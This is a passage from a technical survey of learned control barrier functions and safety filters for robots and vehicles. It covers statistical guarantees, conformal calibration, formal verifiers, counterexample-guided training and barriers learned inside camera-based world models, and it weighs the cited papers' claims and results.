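With one unknown, the sum is $(1-p)^N$, the same expression as before. More unknowns let the solution fit the sample more closely, so the bound gives a larger $p$. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, $p$ is 0.07% for one unknown and about 1.3% for a hundred.

Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, fix the barrier $h$ in advance, which leaves one unknown, $\rho$. They record transitions from $x$ to $x'$ and find the largest $\rho$ for which $h(x') \ge \rho\,|h(x)|$ in all of them. This $\rho$ is negative exactly when the data contain a failure, meaning a step that led to a negative $h$. The method needs no model of the robot or its controller.

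Their main test was the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots with a built-in barrier filter against collisions. They simulated three robots for 100 runs of 100 steps each, with random starts and goals, and found $\rho = 0.953$. Counting each step as a sample, for 10,000 in total, they concluded with confidence $1-10^{-6}$ that robots would come closer than the minimum separation within 100 steps in at most 0.14% of runs.

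That count is doubtful because the theorem needs independent samples, and successive steps of one run are far from independent. If each bad run contained a single bad step, 0.14% of steps could be spread over 14% of runs. Counting the 100 runs as the samples gives nearly the same figure, 13%. In a test with four robots, Akella and Ames halved their bound to 0.07% just by recording each run twice as long. Their follow-up check is much better evidence, since almost none of 50,000 new simulated runs broke the separation. On the physical robots, however, 100 runs produced a counterexample, so the filter's good record in simulation did not carry over.

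A trained network has thousands of unknowns and its training problem is not convex, so the formula above does not apply to it. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses a version of the scenario approach that counts influential samples instead of unknowns. The training procedure tracks a subset of the recorded trajectories that alone would have produced exactly the same network. If this subset is small, most trajectories had no influence on the result, so they act as a test set and the risk bound is correspondingly low. The engineer can therefore use all the data for training and still get a guarantee.

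The trained functions here are barrier certificates, so the controller is already fixed. With 1,000 trajectories of a system with two state variables, the chance that a new trajectory would violate the certificate's conditions was at most 4.4% on average, with a confidence of $1-10^{-5}$. None of the additional simulated trajectories violated them. Checking the same 1,000 trajectories directly for failures, without a certificate, gave a bound of 1.1% in six seconds, while training the certificate took about two hours. Direct testing is therefore the better choice for an engineer who only wants to know how often the system fails. Training a certificate takes longer, but it produces a function that later work might use to design a controller.

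Rickard and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses Lipschitz constants and sampled pairs of successive states. Their method needed much less data, but it proves a weaker statement. On a simulated electric motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 pairs to show with 99% confidence that *every* trajectory is safe, while theirs needed 1,000 trajectories to show with the same confidence that at most 1% are unsafe. On a system with four variables, the earlier method reached a confidence of only $10^{-30}$ with $10^{19}$ pairs, while theirs used 1,000 trajectories and showed that at most 2% are unsafe.

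A guarantee about trajectories partly avoids the boundary problem, because the test runs sample the states that the system reaches in operation. But it holds only for the controller, starting states and run length used in the test. With a safety filter, the nominal policy is part of the controller. If an engineer replaces a gentle planner with an aggressive one, the system will approach other parts of the boundary and the old guarantee will no longer apply.

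Recordings also have gaps in time. A trajectory sampled every tenth of a second can break a condition between two recorded moments. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, close these gaps by demanding extra slack at the recorded moments. The amount is

$$\Delta t\; M_F\,\big(M_{\nabla h} L_F + M_F L_{\nabla h}\big),$$

the time between recordings multiplied by a bound on how fast $\dot h$ can change. The cautious car barrier shows how loose this can be. Under full braking, $\dot h$ is exactly 0.1 at all times, so no extra slack is necessary. At speeds up to 3, the formula still demands a slack of about 2 for recordings 0.1 time units apart. To show that $h$ never falls, the recordings would have to be less than 0.005 apart.

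### Calibrating the error

A learned barrier that fails the strict tests may still be usable if its errors are small and the engineer knows how small. *Conformal prediction* estimates the size of the errors from fresh data. For example, the engineer could simulate 999 new starts of the car under its safest policy. The error for each start is the learned $h$ minus the lowest distance the car reached. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the tenth largest, say 0.3. If the next start comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it exceeds 0.3 with probability at most 1%. The engineer then subtracts 0.3 from $h$. At a speed of 2, an otherwise exact barrier would then require 2.3 units of distance instead of 2.

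The 1% figure is an average over calibration sets. It describes what happens if someone draws 999 starts, calibrates, tests one more start, and repeats this many times. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the true rate for that set may be higher than 1%. A stronger form of the guarantee also states a confidence level. With these numbers, for about 95% of calibration sets, at most 1.6% of new starts exceed the error.

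MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) use the stronger form in *CPED-NCBFs*. They start from Robey and colleagues' construction but object that a steep network needs large margins, which make the certified set too small. Their method first trains the network with zero margins, then scores it on states not used in training, separately for the safe, failure and decrease conditions. If the chosen quantile of a score shows a violation, the size of the violation becomes the new margin and training resumes. The guarantee covers a share of the states in each of the three sets, so it can miss violations near the boundary, as random testing can, unless the engineer samples there.

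The guarantee also applies only to the network that produced the scores. After retraining, the engineer has to calibrate again with new states. Repeating this until a network passes lowers the true confidence below the stated level, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

Kim and colleagues calibrate their Reachability Barrier Networks by shifting the whole barrier. For the three-car problem, they drew 3 million starting states, simulated the network's own safest policy from each, and compared the lowest clearance in each simulation with the learned value at its start. They used the errors to choose a shift $b$ such that between 98.5% and 99.5% of the starts with learned values above $b$ were safe. The filter then uses $h-b$, which has the same gradient as $h$ but a smaller certified set. Higher gains needed a larger shift for the same guarantee.

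The shift eliminated the remaining unsafe certifications in tests with the quadratic-program filter, but the filter now rejected safe starts in 6.8% of runs at a gain of 0, 12% at 0.5 and 16% at 1. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test runs. If there were no unsafe certifications in 500 runs, their true rate would be at most 0.6% with 95% confidence.

That result is encouraging, but the calibration does not explain it. The guarantee covers starting states and holds only if the car follows the network's safest policy from then on. A filter lets each car pursue its goal until the constraint binds, and Kim and colleagues did not calibrate on such runs. Subtracting a constant from $h$ does not repair the decrease condition either, because it leaves $\dot h$ unchanged and lowers the rate at which $h$ may fall. A state that had no suitable action before still has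 none if it remains certified.

All conformal guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, and a filter can break this assumption. In Kim and colleagues' tests on real TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots, the filter brought robots to a deadlock. The robots then drifted out of the region that the network had trained on and collided. At a gain of 1, more than half of the collisions happened outside that region.

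### Validity and coverage

Sampled tests are a good way to compare barriers, even though they guarantee nothing. Tan and colleagues propose two measures. *Validity* is the share of sampled states at which neither barrier condition fails. *Coverage* is the share of sampled states that the barrier certifies. An engineer needs both, because a barrier of $-1$ everywhere has a validity of 100% and a coverage of zero. Tan and colleagues found that coverage tended to fall during training as validity rose.

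They applied the measures to their critics for the CartPole task, in which an episode lasts up to 500 steps. One version of the network could output any number, and the other only values within the theoretically possible range. The last column shows how long a random policy kept the pole up with the critic as its safety filter. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Network output | Agent's return | Validity | Coverage | Steps with a filtered random policy |
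|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 493 | 48% | 77% | 9 |
| Restricted to possible values | 500 | 75% | 48% | 21 |

Judged by return, the usual standard in reinforcement learning, both agents had practically solved the task. Their critics' average training errors were also similar, at 2.4 and 2.1. Yet one barrier violates the conditions at a quarter of the sampled states and the other at more than half. Return can't be used to detect these violations because a good agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so its return depends on a small set of states, while a filter has to work in the states that a worse policy reaches.

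The validity figures make the barriers look better than they are, because only certified states can count as violations. If both measures come from the same samples, about 68% of the states that the unrestricted critic certified violate a condition, as do about 52% of those that the restricted critic certified. The share of violations among certified states would be more useful to report.

Tan and colleagues improved the restricted critic by adding a penalty for positive values at failure states, which agents rarely visit during training. The resulting critic reached about 100% validity and was their best filter. Some episodes with the random policy still ended in failure. They attributed this to validity being statistical evidence rather than a proof.

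## Proving the conditions for every state

To prove that a barrier is valid, engineers use a *verifier*, a program that tries to rule out violations across a whole region of states. It calculates the network's behavior across the region from the network's weights, rather than relying on individual samples.

### What the verifier looks for

A barrier is invalid if some state with $h(x) \ge 0$ fits either of these descriptions:

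1. The state is a failure.
2. No allowed action satisfies the decrease condition there:
$$\max_u\ \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \kappa h(x) < 0.$$

The verifier searches for such a state, called a *counterexample*. If it can show that none exists, the barrier is valid throughout the region.

The search for certified failures involves only the network's output, and researchers had already built tools for similar problems, such as checking that no small change to an image alters a classifier's answer. The decrease condition is harder to check because it contains the network's gradient, multiplied by dynamics that may include sines and exponentials. It also requires that at least one action work at every certified state, so proving a state is a counterexample means showing that all of its infinitely many possible actions fail.

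As in training, input limits with flat sides reduce the infinite number of actions to the corners. If each actuator ranges from $-1$ to $1$, the verifier doesn't even have to list them, because the best total contribution of the actuators is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g^{\top}\nabla h$. For the car, the verifier looks for a state with

$$h \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial d} + \left|\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\right| + \kappa h < 0.$$

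With the flawed candidate $h = d-s$ and a gain of 1, the second inequality becomes $1 + d - 2s < 0$. The state $d=3$, $s=3$ satisfies both inequalities, so it is a counterexample.

Some verifiers simplify the problem by testing only the action of one fixed controller, but this can reject a good barrier. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a small aircraft steers around a tree trunk. A solver found a state near the edge of the certified set where the nominal controller made $h$ fall at a rate of 1.30. A turning rate of zero would have made $h$ rise slightly there. A filter could therefore have corrected the controller, so the state was not a counterexample to the barrier.

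### Logic solvers

The most general verifiers are *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers*, which decide whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. The engineer writes a formula over real numbers that describes a counterexample. Solvers such as dReal and iSAT3 divide the state space into boxes, calculate the range of each expression over a box, and discard the box if the formula can't be true anywhere in it. They split the remaining boxes and repeat. If no boxes remain, this proves that the barrier is valid. A box that remains at the smallest permitted size yields a possible counterexample, and dReal's counterexamples may satisfy the formula only to within a small tolerance.

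In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) jointly trained a controller with five hidden neurons and a barrier certificate with ten, then verified the pair with iSAT3. Their systems had two or three state variables and included a pendulum and a bicycle. For a car following a line, the first pair of networks reached zero training loss without a decrease margin, but the proof failed. The proof succeeded after the researchers raised the margin to 0.01 and continued training. The margin compensated for small errors in the solver's calculations, including those from straight-line approximations of the activation functions.

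Larger margins don't always help, because fast motion alone can make $\dot h$ large. Suppose the gradient of $h$ has length 1 and the state moves at speed 10, at an angle of 89 degrees to the gradient. Then $\dot h$ is about 0.17, which looks like a comfortable margin, but an error of just over one degree in the gradient's direction could make $\dot h$ negative. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a loss term that depends only on the angle.

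The main limitation of these solvers is network size. In the 2023 tests by Zhang and colleagues, dReal verified a barrier for a system with two state variables in 0.36 seconds with a network of 20 hidden neurons and in 1.3 seconds with 32. With 64 neurons, it had not finished after three hours. Another solver, Z3, had not finished after three hours even with 20 neurons.

### Listing the pieces of a ReLU network

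A ReLU network is linear between the jumps in its slope, which makes it easier to verify, although the jumps themselves are bad for a filter. The network divides the state space into flat-sided regions within which no neuron switches on or off. By Nagumo's theorem, the system can stay in the certified set if a suitable action exists everywhere on the set's boundary, so the verifier only has to check the regions that the boundary crosses.

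For the car, consider a network $h = d - r(s)$, where the required distance $r$ has slope 1 up to speed 1, slope 2 from there to speed 2, and slope 3 from there to speed 3. Full braking gives $\dot h = -s + \text{slope}$, which is never negative because each slope equals the highest speed on its piece. The edge $h = 0$ crosses three pieces, so three checks prove the condition at every speed up to 3. The barrier is conservative, since it requires 6 units of distance at speed 3 when the car needs only 4.5. Six pieces of half the width would reduce this to 5.25 but double the number of checks.

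Zhang and colleagues list the linear pieces of $h$ in two stages. First, they divide the state space into boxes and keep those in which $h$ might be zero. Then, in each remaining box, they work out which neurons could switch on or off and use linear programs to discard combinations that never occur where $h = 0$.

To check a piece, the verifier must determine whether any allowed action works there. It uses Farkas' lemma: a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them is a contradiction. For $h=d-s$ at $d=3$, $s=3$, the barrier requires $u \le -3$ and the brakes require $-u \le 1$. Adding these gives $0 \le -2$, so no action works. The verifier can therefore search for a state and the multipliers that produce such a contradiction, instead of checking actions one by one.

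### Where the pieces meet

At a kink, where two or more pieces meet, $h$ has no gradient. A random sample has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink, but kinks can still make a barrier invalid. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with the barrier $h = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$ and the system

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2,$$

with no limits on $u$. Wherever the gradient exists, some action satisfies the decrease condition. Yet from any certified state with $x_2 > 0.2$, $x_2$ grows until the system leaves the set, whatever the controller does.

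The problem is at the corner $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$, where no single action keeps $h$ from falling on both sides. Just to the right of the corner, $u$ must be about $-5$ or less, which pushes the system to the left. Just to the left of it, $u$ must be about $5$ or more, which pushes the system back to the right.

Zhang and colleagues replace the gradient condition at a kink with the requirement that some allowed action move the system into one of the adjoining pieces, or along its border, without $h$ decreasing on that piece. They prove that some controller can keep the system in the set exactly when this condition holds at every kink on the set's edge and the ordinary condition holds everywhere else on the edge. The three-piece car barrier passes at speed 2 because full braking moves the car into the piece with slope 2, where $\dot h = -2+2 = 0$. At a kink, the filter solves one quadratic program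 for each adjoining piece and uses the answer closest to the nominal action.

Checking the conditions only at the edge of the set doesn't guarantee that the filter's quadratic program has a solution inside it. The function $h = e^{d}(d - s^2/2)$ has the same sign as the car's true barrier everywhere, and full braking keeps it at zero on the edge, so it passes an edge-only check. Inside the set, however, $h$ falls at a rate of $s\,h$ even under full braking. With a gain of 1, the program has no solution at speeds above 1, even far from the wall. A gain of 3 works at speeds up to 3. After an edge-only proof, the engineer still has to check that the gain works in the rest of the set.

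### Training for fewer pieces

For a system with two state variables, Zhang and colleagues verified a network with a single layer of 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds, because the edge crossed only 548 pieces. The number of pieces grows rapidly with the number of state variables. For a spacecraft approaching a target, with six state variables, a network with three layers of 32 neurons had 207,405 pieces on its edge. Verification took 3.9 hours, most of it spent listing the pieces.

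In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of pieces during training. They sample states near the edge and penalise differences between them in which neurons are on. Since a neuron's on-off state has no useful gradient, they replace it with a steep sigmoid. They also group the samples into clusters and compare states only within a cluster, because pushing the same neurons to be on along the whole edge could distort the barrier.

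For the spacecraft, with a network of four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the number of edge pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the certified set. For an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, with a network of the same size, the number fell from 40 to 13, but the certified set lost about 6% of its coverage.

*SEEV* also lists the pieces differently. It finds one edge piece by repeatedly halving a line between a safe state and an unsafe one. It then switches one neuron at a time, uses a linear program to test whether the neighbouring piece also touches the edge, and repeats this from each new edge piece. This covers only one connected part of the edge, so the search must start again for each separate part. Simple tests then settle most pieces and kinks, and only the rest require a nonlinear solver. Verifying the spacecraft barrier with four layers of eight neurons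 took 60 seconds, compared with 299 for the 2023 method.

### Enclosing the network between linear functions

Listing a network's linear pieces works only for ReLU networks, but many barriers use smooth units such as tanh. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* handles these by bounding everything in the query from above and below. Over a small region, it encloses each neuron's curve between two straight lines. Carrying these lines through the layers gives two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output there.

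The gradient needs an extra step, because it is a product of the slopes of the layers. If two quantities $a$ and $b$ are never below $a_0$ and $b_0$, then $(a-a_0)(b-b_0) \ge 0$, and so

$$ab \ \ge\ a_0 b + b_0 a - a_0 b_0.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $a$ and $b$. The method applies this rule (a *McCormick relaxation*) layer by layer to bound the gradient. It also approximates the dynamics by a linear function with a guaranteed error bound, and uses the rule again to bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics.

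The regions are triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A linear function takes its lowest value over such a region at one of the corners, so each check is quick. If the lower bound on the decrease condition is nonnegative throughout a region, the condition holds there. If the upper bound is negative at a state that the bounds show to be certified, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise the bounds are too loose, and the method splits the region in two by cutting its longest edge. A graphics card can process many regions at once.

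Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, also split regions, but they put a separate numerical range on $h$, on each entry of its gradient and on the motion. The cautious car barrier $h = d - 0.1\,s - s^2/2$ shows what this loses. Under full braking,

$$\dot h = -s + (0.1 + s) = 0.1.$$

The first $s$ comes from the motion and the second from the gradient. If the verifier uses a separate range for each, it has to combine the highest speed in the first with the lowest in the second. Over a box that spans a speed range of $w$, it can then prove only $\dot h \ge 0.1 - w$, so boxes at the edge of the set must span a speed range of less than 0.1. Linear bounds keep both terms as functions of the same speed, so the terms cancel here however large the region is.

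Like a covering sample, neither approach can prove the exact barrier $d - s^2/2$, so training needs a decrease margin here too.

The table compares running times. Except for the network in the third row, dReal either took far longer than the specialised method or did not finish. It can't handle the spacecraft directly because it needs an explicit formula for the controller.

| Method | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | dReal |
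|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pieces, 2023 | 2 | 1,024 | 108 s | over 3 h |
| Edge pieces, 2023 | 3 | 64, 64 | 3.3 h | over 6 h |
| Edge pieces, 2023 | 2 | 20 | 0.43 s | 0.36 s |
| *SEEV* | 6 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 60 s | not applicable |
| *SEEV* | 8 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 22 s | over 3 h |
| Linear bounds | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Linear bounds | 2 to 4 | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | timed out |
| Linear bounds | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | 36 min | no result |

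The rows come from different systems and computers, so they cannot be used to rank the specialised methods. The verification in the last row required about three million regions, although the network was no larger than the one verified in 1.7 seconds.

The systems with six and eight state variables both have linear dynamics, which makes the check on each piece much easier, and the one with eight has no control input. The largest nonlinear systems in these tests had three state variables for the ReLU methods and four for linear bounds, far fewer than the sixteen in the F-16 model.

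### Returning counterexamples to training

When a proof fails, the counterexample shows where the network needs to improve. In *counterexample-guided* training, the engineer trains a network, runs the verifier, adds any counterexamples to the training data and trains again. Reusing data doesn't weaken the proof, because the final check covers every state in the region from scratch, though the same reuse would undermine a statistical test.

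*SEEV* compares training with and without counterexamples on two systems, with four network sizes and three runs of each. Training without counterexamples produced a provable barrier in 1 of 24 runs, while training with them produced one in 12 of 24. All runs had a limit of 50 passes through the data.

The other 12 runs show that the loop may not succeed within a practical time limit. It can go on forever if the network is too small to represent a valid barrier, or if the safe labels include states from which failure is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues also found that fixing a violation at one state can create one at another. If the solver returns only one state at a time, retraining may move the violation only slightly.

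Wang and colleagues use a verifier that returns many states at once. It splits boxes of states down to a minimum size and adds the centres of all undecided boxes to the training data. On a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 tanh neurons, training and verification together took 20 minutes. With a logic solver in the same loop, training had not produced a valid barrier after 100 rounds and 89 minutes. The solver took 1.34 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for the box method.

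An undecided box may contain no violation, because the bounds may be too loose. Wang and colleagues therefore state that a failed verification doesn't show that the barrier is invalid, and that training isn't guaranteed to converge. They also require the decrease condition at every non-failure state, even outside the certified set, which the braking car's true barrier would not satisfy. The pendulum was a fairly easy case because its motor can produce more than twice the torque needed to hold it up at any angle, which lets it recover from states where a weaker machine could not.

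### Repairing a barrier locally

Retraining changes the network everywhere, even when the violations are confined to a small region. In 2023, Tonkens and colleagues proposed instead repairing a learned barrier with a local reachability computation. Their method stores the barrier's values on a grid and, starting from the learned values, recomputes them only where the conditions fail near the edge.

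Suppose a learned barrier for the car is exact except between speeds 1.9 and 2.1, where it is 0.2 too high. It certifies the state $d=1.85$, $s=2$, from which the car can't stop in time. After 0.1 time units of full braking, the car is at $d=1.655$, $s=1.9$, where $h$ is $-0.15$. No other action does better, so the repair lowers the value at the first state to $-0.15$, which is correct. States at slightly higher speeds may have passed the check only because braking led to this overvalued state, so the repair must recheck them and lower the value of any that fail. It stops when no state near the edge fails, without changing the rest of the barrier.

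Repairing the learned barrier takes much less computation than a full grid solution if the barrier is nearly right, but not if it is badly wrong, because the corrections then spread across the grid. The repaired barrier is also stored on a grid, so the method is practical only for systems with few state variables, and its guarantee is subject to the grid's numerical error.

### What the proof covers

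A proof applies only to the equations the engineer gave the verifier. Suppose the model has full braking power but the car's worn brakes deliver only 80% of it. The barrier $d - s^2/2$ is valid for the model, but the real car at $d=2$, $s=2$ needs 2.5 units to stop and hits the wall. The section on running the filter covers such errors. These continuous-time proofs also assume the controller can change its action at every instant, which no digital controller can do.

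The proof also covers only the region that the verifier searched. If that region includes distances up to 10 and speeds up to 3, the car's filter with gain 1 permits acceleration at $d=10$, $s=3$. The car can therefore exceed speed 3, where nobody has checked the network. One benchmark in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* has a similar gap. It defines failure only by the position of a cart and searches pole angles up to 30 degrees. Its formula does not require the barrier to be negative at the largest angles, so the proof alone does not rule out the pole tipping past 30 degrees. An engineer can close the gap by treating the borders of the region as failures.

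### Proofs without a known model

If the dynamics are unknown, the equations can sometimes be reconstructed from data. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer can list every kind of term that might appear in the equations, such as $x_1$, $e^{-x_1}$ or $\sin^2(x_1)$. The list may contain unnecessary terms. The next state is then a weighted sum of these terms with unknown weights, and one recorded trajectory determines the weights exactly if it is noise-free, long enough and varied enough. A logic solver can then check the conditions using the reconstructed equations.

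Suppose a driver brakes in proportion to speed, so that each step multiplies $s$ by 0.9 and reduces $d$ by $0.1s$. If the engineer knows that only $d$ and $s$ appear in the equations, there are four unknown weights. The two steps between the recorded states $(5, 2)$, $(4.8, 1.8)$ and $(4.62, 1.62)$ are enough to find all four.

Wooding and colleagues also relax the barrier conditions. In their main example, in the sign convention used here, $h$ may fall by up to 0.1 in one step, as long as it is no lower after two steps than at the start. To allow for the temporary fall, $h$ must be below $-0.1$ at every failure state. The system had two state variables and six listed terms, and the network had four hidden neurons. dReal rejected the first network, which was then retrained with 20 extra points near the counterexample. dReal accepted the retrained network, although it would have failed the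 ordinary one-step condition. A simpler polynomial system took seven rounds.

These functions are barrier certificates for systems without a control input, so they can't yet serve as filters. The method still depends on a logic solver, with the same limits on network size. Its assumptions are hard to meet on a real machine, because every sensor has noise and an engineer may not know every term in its equations. If air resistance added an $s^2$ term to the car's equations, two recorded steps would still give four weights that fit the data perfectly, and the solver would prove safety for the wrong equations. A third step would usually reveal the mistake, because no set of four weights would fit all three.

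## Filtering from camera images and learned representations

Most of the filters described so far receive the exact state. A robot with a camera receives pixels, so it must convert them into a state before the filter can evaluate $h$. Engineers can estimate the usual state variables from the image and allow for the estimation error, or they can let a network learn its own representation of the scene and define the barrier on that. A learned representation also suits failures that nobody can write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

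### Allowing for perception errors

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, added error bounds to the construction from expert data. They assume that an estimator turns each image into an estimated state $\hat x$ that is at most $\Delta_x$ from the true one. The dynamics model $\hat f + \hat g\,u$ also has known error bounds, $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$. Let

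$$B(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(\hat f(x)+\hat g(x)u\big) + \kappa h(x) - \lVert\nabla h(x)\rVert\,\big(\Delta_f + \Delta_g\lVert u\rVert\big).$$

The last term is the most by which a modelling error could lower $\dot h$. A *robust output control barrier function* is an $h$ for which, at every image the robot could receive in the certified set, some allowed action satisfies

$$B(\hat x,u) \;\ge\; L_B(u)\,\Delta_x,$$

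where $L_B(u)$ is a Lipschitz constant of $B$ near $\hat x$. The right-hand side covers every state that the image might show. With all the errors at zero, this is the ordinary decrease condition.

Suppose a camera measures the braking car's distance to within 0.2 and everything else is exact. The gain is 1 and $B$ changes by 1 per unit of distance, so the robust condition adds a margin of 0.2. At an estimated $d=3$, $s=2$, the filter requires $u \le -0.6$ instead of $-0.5$. At an estimated $d=2.1$, $s=2$, it requires $u \le -1.05$, which is more braking than the car can deliver. The exact barrier $d - s^2/2$ therefore fails the robust condition, and training must produce a more cautious function.

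The theory also requires that an image determine the state. A single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, so the estimator may need a sequence of images.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in the CARLA driving simulator. The expert was an ordinary feedback controller with access to the true state, and the training data came from one left turn. The barrier had four inputs: the speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the distance from the lane's centre line and the heading error. An 18-layer image network estimated the distance from the centre line, and the filter received the other three inputs directly. The method used the outermost 40% of the recorded states as unsafe samples.

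The car followed its lane on both the training course and an unseen course, but its largest deviations exceeded the expert's by more with images as input than with the true state. The only reported collision happened on the unseen course with the true state as input. The researchers chose the perception error bound of 0.1 and the Lipschitz constants by hand, and they show the image network's accuracy only on its training data. The theorem is sound, but the experiment does not establish that the theorem's assumptions held.

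### A barrier inside a world model

Four years later, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) dropped the hand-chosen state altogether. In it, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A short list of coordinates can't describe the shape of a soft bag, and nobody has equations for how the sweets move.

LatentCBF starts from a *world model*, a network trained on recordings of the robot. It encodes camera images as a list of numbers, the *latent state* $z$, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. People label recorded images as showing a failure or not, and a second network learns a margin function $\ell(z)$ from these labels. Reinforcement learning then trains a reachability critic $Q(z,a)$ and a *safety policy*, which picks the action with the highest $Q$. This last step uses the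 world model's predictions instead of the real robot, so it causes no real spills.

Earlier latent safety filters used such critics to switch between the task policy and the safety policy. In June 2026, Nakamura and colleagues reported two faults that prevent replacing this switch with a decrease condition, even though a reachability value is also a barrier.

### A yes-or-no margin

People can easily tell whether sweets have spilled onto the table, but they can't quantify how close a bag is to spilling. The labels are therefore binary, and a network trained to reproduce them outputs nearly the same positive number for every safe image and nearly the same negative number for every image of a failure.

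Suppose the braking car's margin is 1 before a crash and $-1$ afterwards. From $d=3$, $s=2$, the exact critic gives both full braking and full acceleration for 0.1 time units a value of 1, because the car could still stop after either, so the decrease condition permits both. The critic's values differ between actions only when one of them would make the crash unavoidable, so the filter intervenes as late and as abruptly as a switching filter.

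Nakamura and colleagues support the link between margin and critic with a bound. Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the Lipschitz constants of the margin and of the discounted reachability value, and let $L_f$ bound how far apart one step can move two neighbouring states. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \;\le\; L_\ell\,\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}.$$

The proof has two cases, one for each term of the minimum in the value's equation. If the current margin is smaller, the value changes no faster than the margin. If the next value is smaller, then $L_V \le (1-\gamma)L_\ell + \gamma L_f L_V$, and solving this for $L_V$ requires $\gamma L_f<1$.

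That condition is strict. With the robot critic's $\gamma$ of 0.995, it allows a step to increase the distance between two states by at most 0.5%. The braking car exceeds this limit. With steps of 0.1, two cars at different speeds move apart fast enough to make $L_f$ about 1.05, so the bound needs a $\gamma$ below about 0.95. With margins of 1 and $-1$, a critic with a $\gamma$ this low classifies a state as safe even when an unavoidable crash is only 14 steps away. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is not guaranteed to hold in a latent space, and that contact between objects can make the bound weak.

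The bound is an upper limit, so it proves only that a smooth margin gives a smooth value. The evidence that a steep margin gives a steep value comes from the experiments.

### A critic that has only seen caution

Reinforcement learning normally trains the critic on the safety policy's own behaviour. In the bag task, that policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic has little or no data on what happens when the robot drags the bag along the table. But a filter has to evaluate such actions, because it looks for a safe action close to the one the task policy chose.

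This rarely matters in ordinary reinforcement learning, which discards the critic once the policy is good. Standard algorithms even bias the critic towards low values to protect the policy from overestimates. A filter uses the critic's values directly, so a bias in either direction affects its decisions.

### The two remedies

To smooth the margin, Nakamura and colleagues borrowed a loss from image generation:

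$$\lambda_1\Big(\underset{\text{failed}}{\text{average}}\ \ell(z) - \underset{\text{safe}}{\text{average}}\ \ell(z)\Big) + \lambda_2\,\underset{\hat z}{\text{average}}\,\big(\lVert\nabla \ell(\hat z)\rVert-\beta\big)^2 + \lambda_3\,(\text{sign errors}).$$

The first term pushes the two groups apart. The second, the *gradient penalty*, pulls the slope towards a chosen value $\beta$ at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. It penalises slopes that are too shallow or too steep, so the margin has to change gradually over the whole distance. Adding a constant to $\ell$ changes neither term, so the third term is needed to put the zero level at the edge of failure.

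This requires no new labels, but it doesn't add information about how close a bag is to spilling. The margin now reflects distance in the world model's representation, which helps only if states with similar representations are also similarly close to failure.

Half of the critic's training episodes follow the task policy and half follow the safety policy. Each episode starts from a recorded image and lasts only eight steps, because the world model's predictions get worse over longer periods. In episodes that follow the task policy, the training target uses that policy's next action instead of the safest one. The critic's value for a task action therefore partly reflects what happens if the task policy continues, as in So and colleagues' policy values. This value may be lower than the true reachability value, which would make the filter more cautious.

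### Scoring thousands of actions

The filter searches for the action that satisfies the discrete decrease condition on $Q$, with decay $\eta$, and is closest to the task policy's action. It treats the safety policy's action as the best available and subtracts a small margin from both values to allow for errors in the critic. The arm's seven-dimensional action space is too large to search on a grid.

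Nakamura and colleagues instead sample 7,600 actions along 19 line segments, with 400 on each. Some segments run from the task policy's action to the safety policy's, and others run from one of these to no motion. A segment may vary the whole motion or only one direction. If no sample passes, the robot takes the safety policy's action. The filter corrects more than necessary when the nearest acceptable action lies off all 19 segments.

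The filter can evaluate all the samples in about 10 milliseconds because the critic takes the action as an input. When the filter instead used the world model to predict the result of each action, 30 samples took 115 milliseconds, and 50 exceeded the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

### What the tests found

In the simulated test, a Dubins car had to pass two round obstacles using images and its heading as input. The task policy avoided collisions in only 41 of 100 runs. The gradient penalty cut the margin's largest single-step jump from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the margin less accurate as a classifier.

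| Margin | Average correction, switching | Average correction, decrease condition | Change | Runs without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gradient penalty | 1.5 | 1.3 | −13% | 97% |
| With gradient penalty | 2.0 | 1.1 | −45% | 100% |

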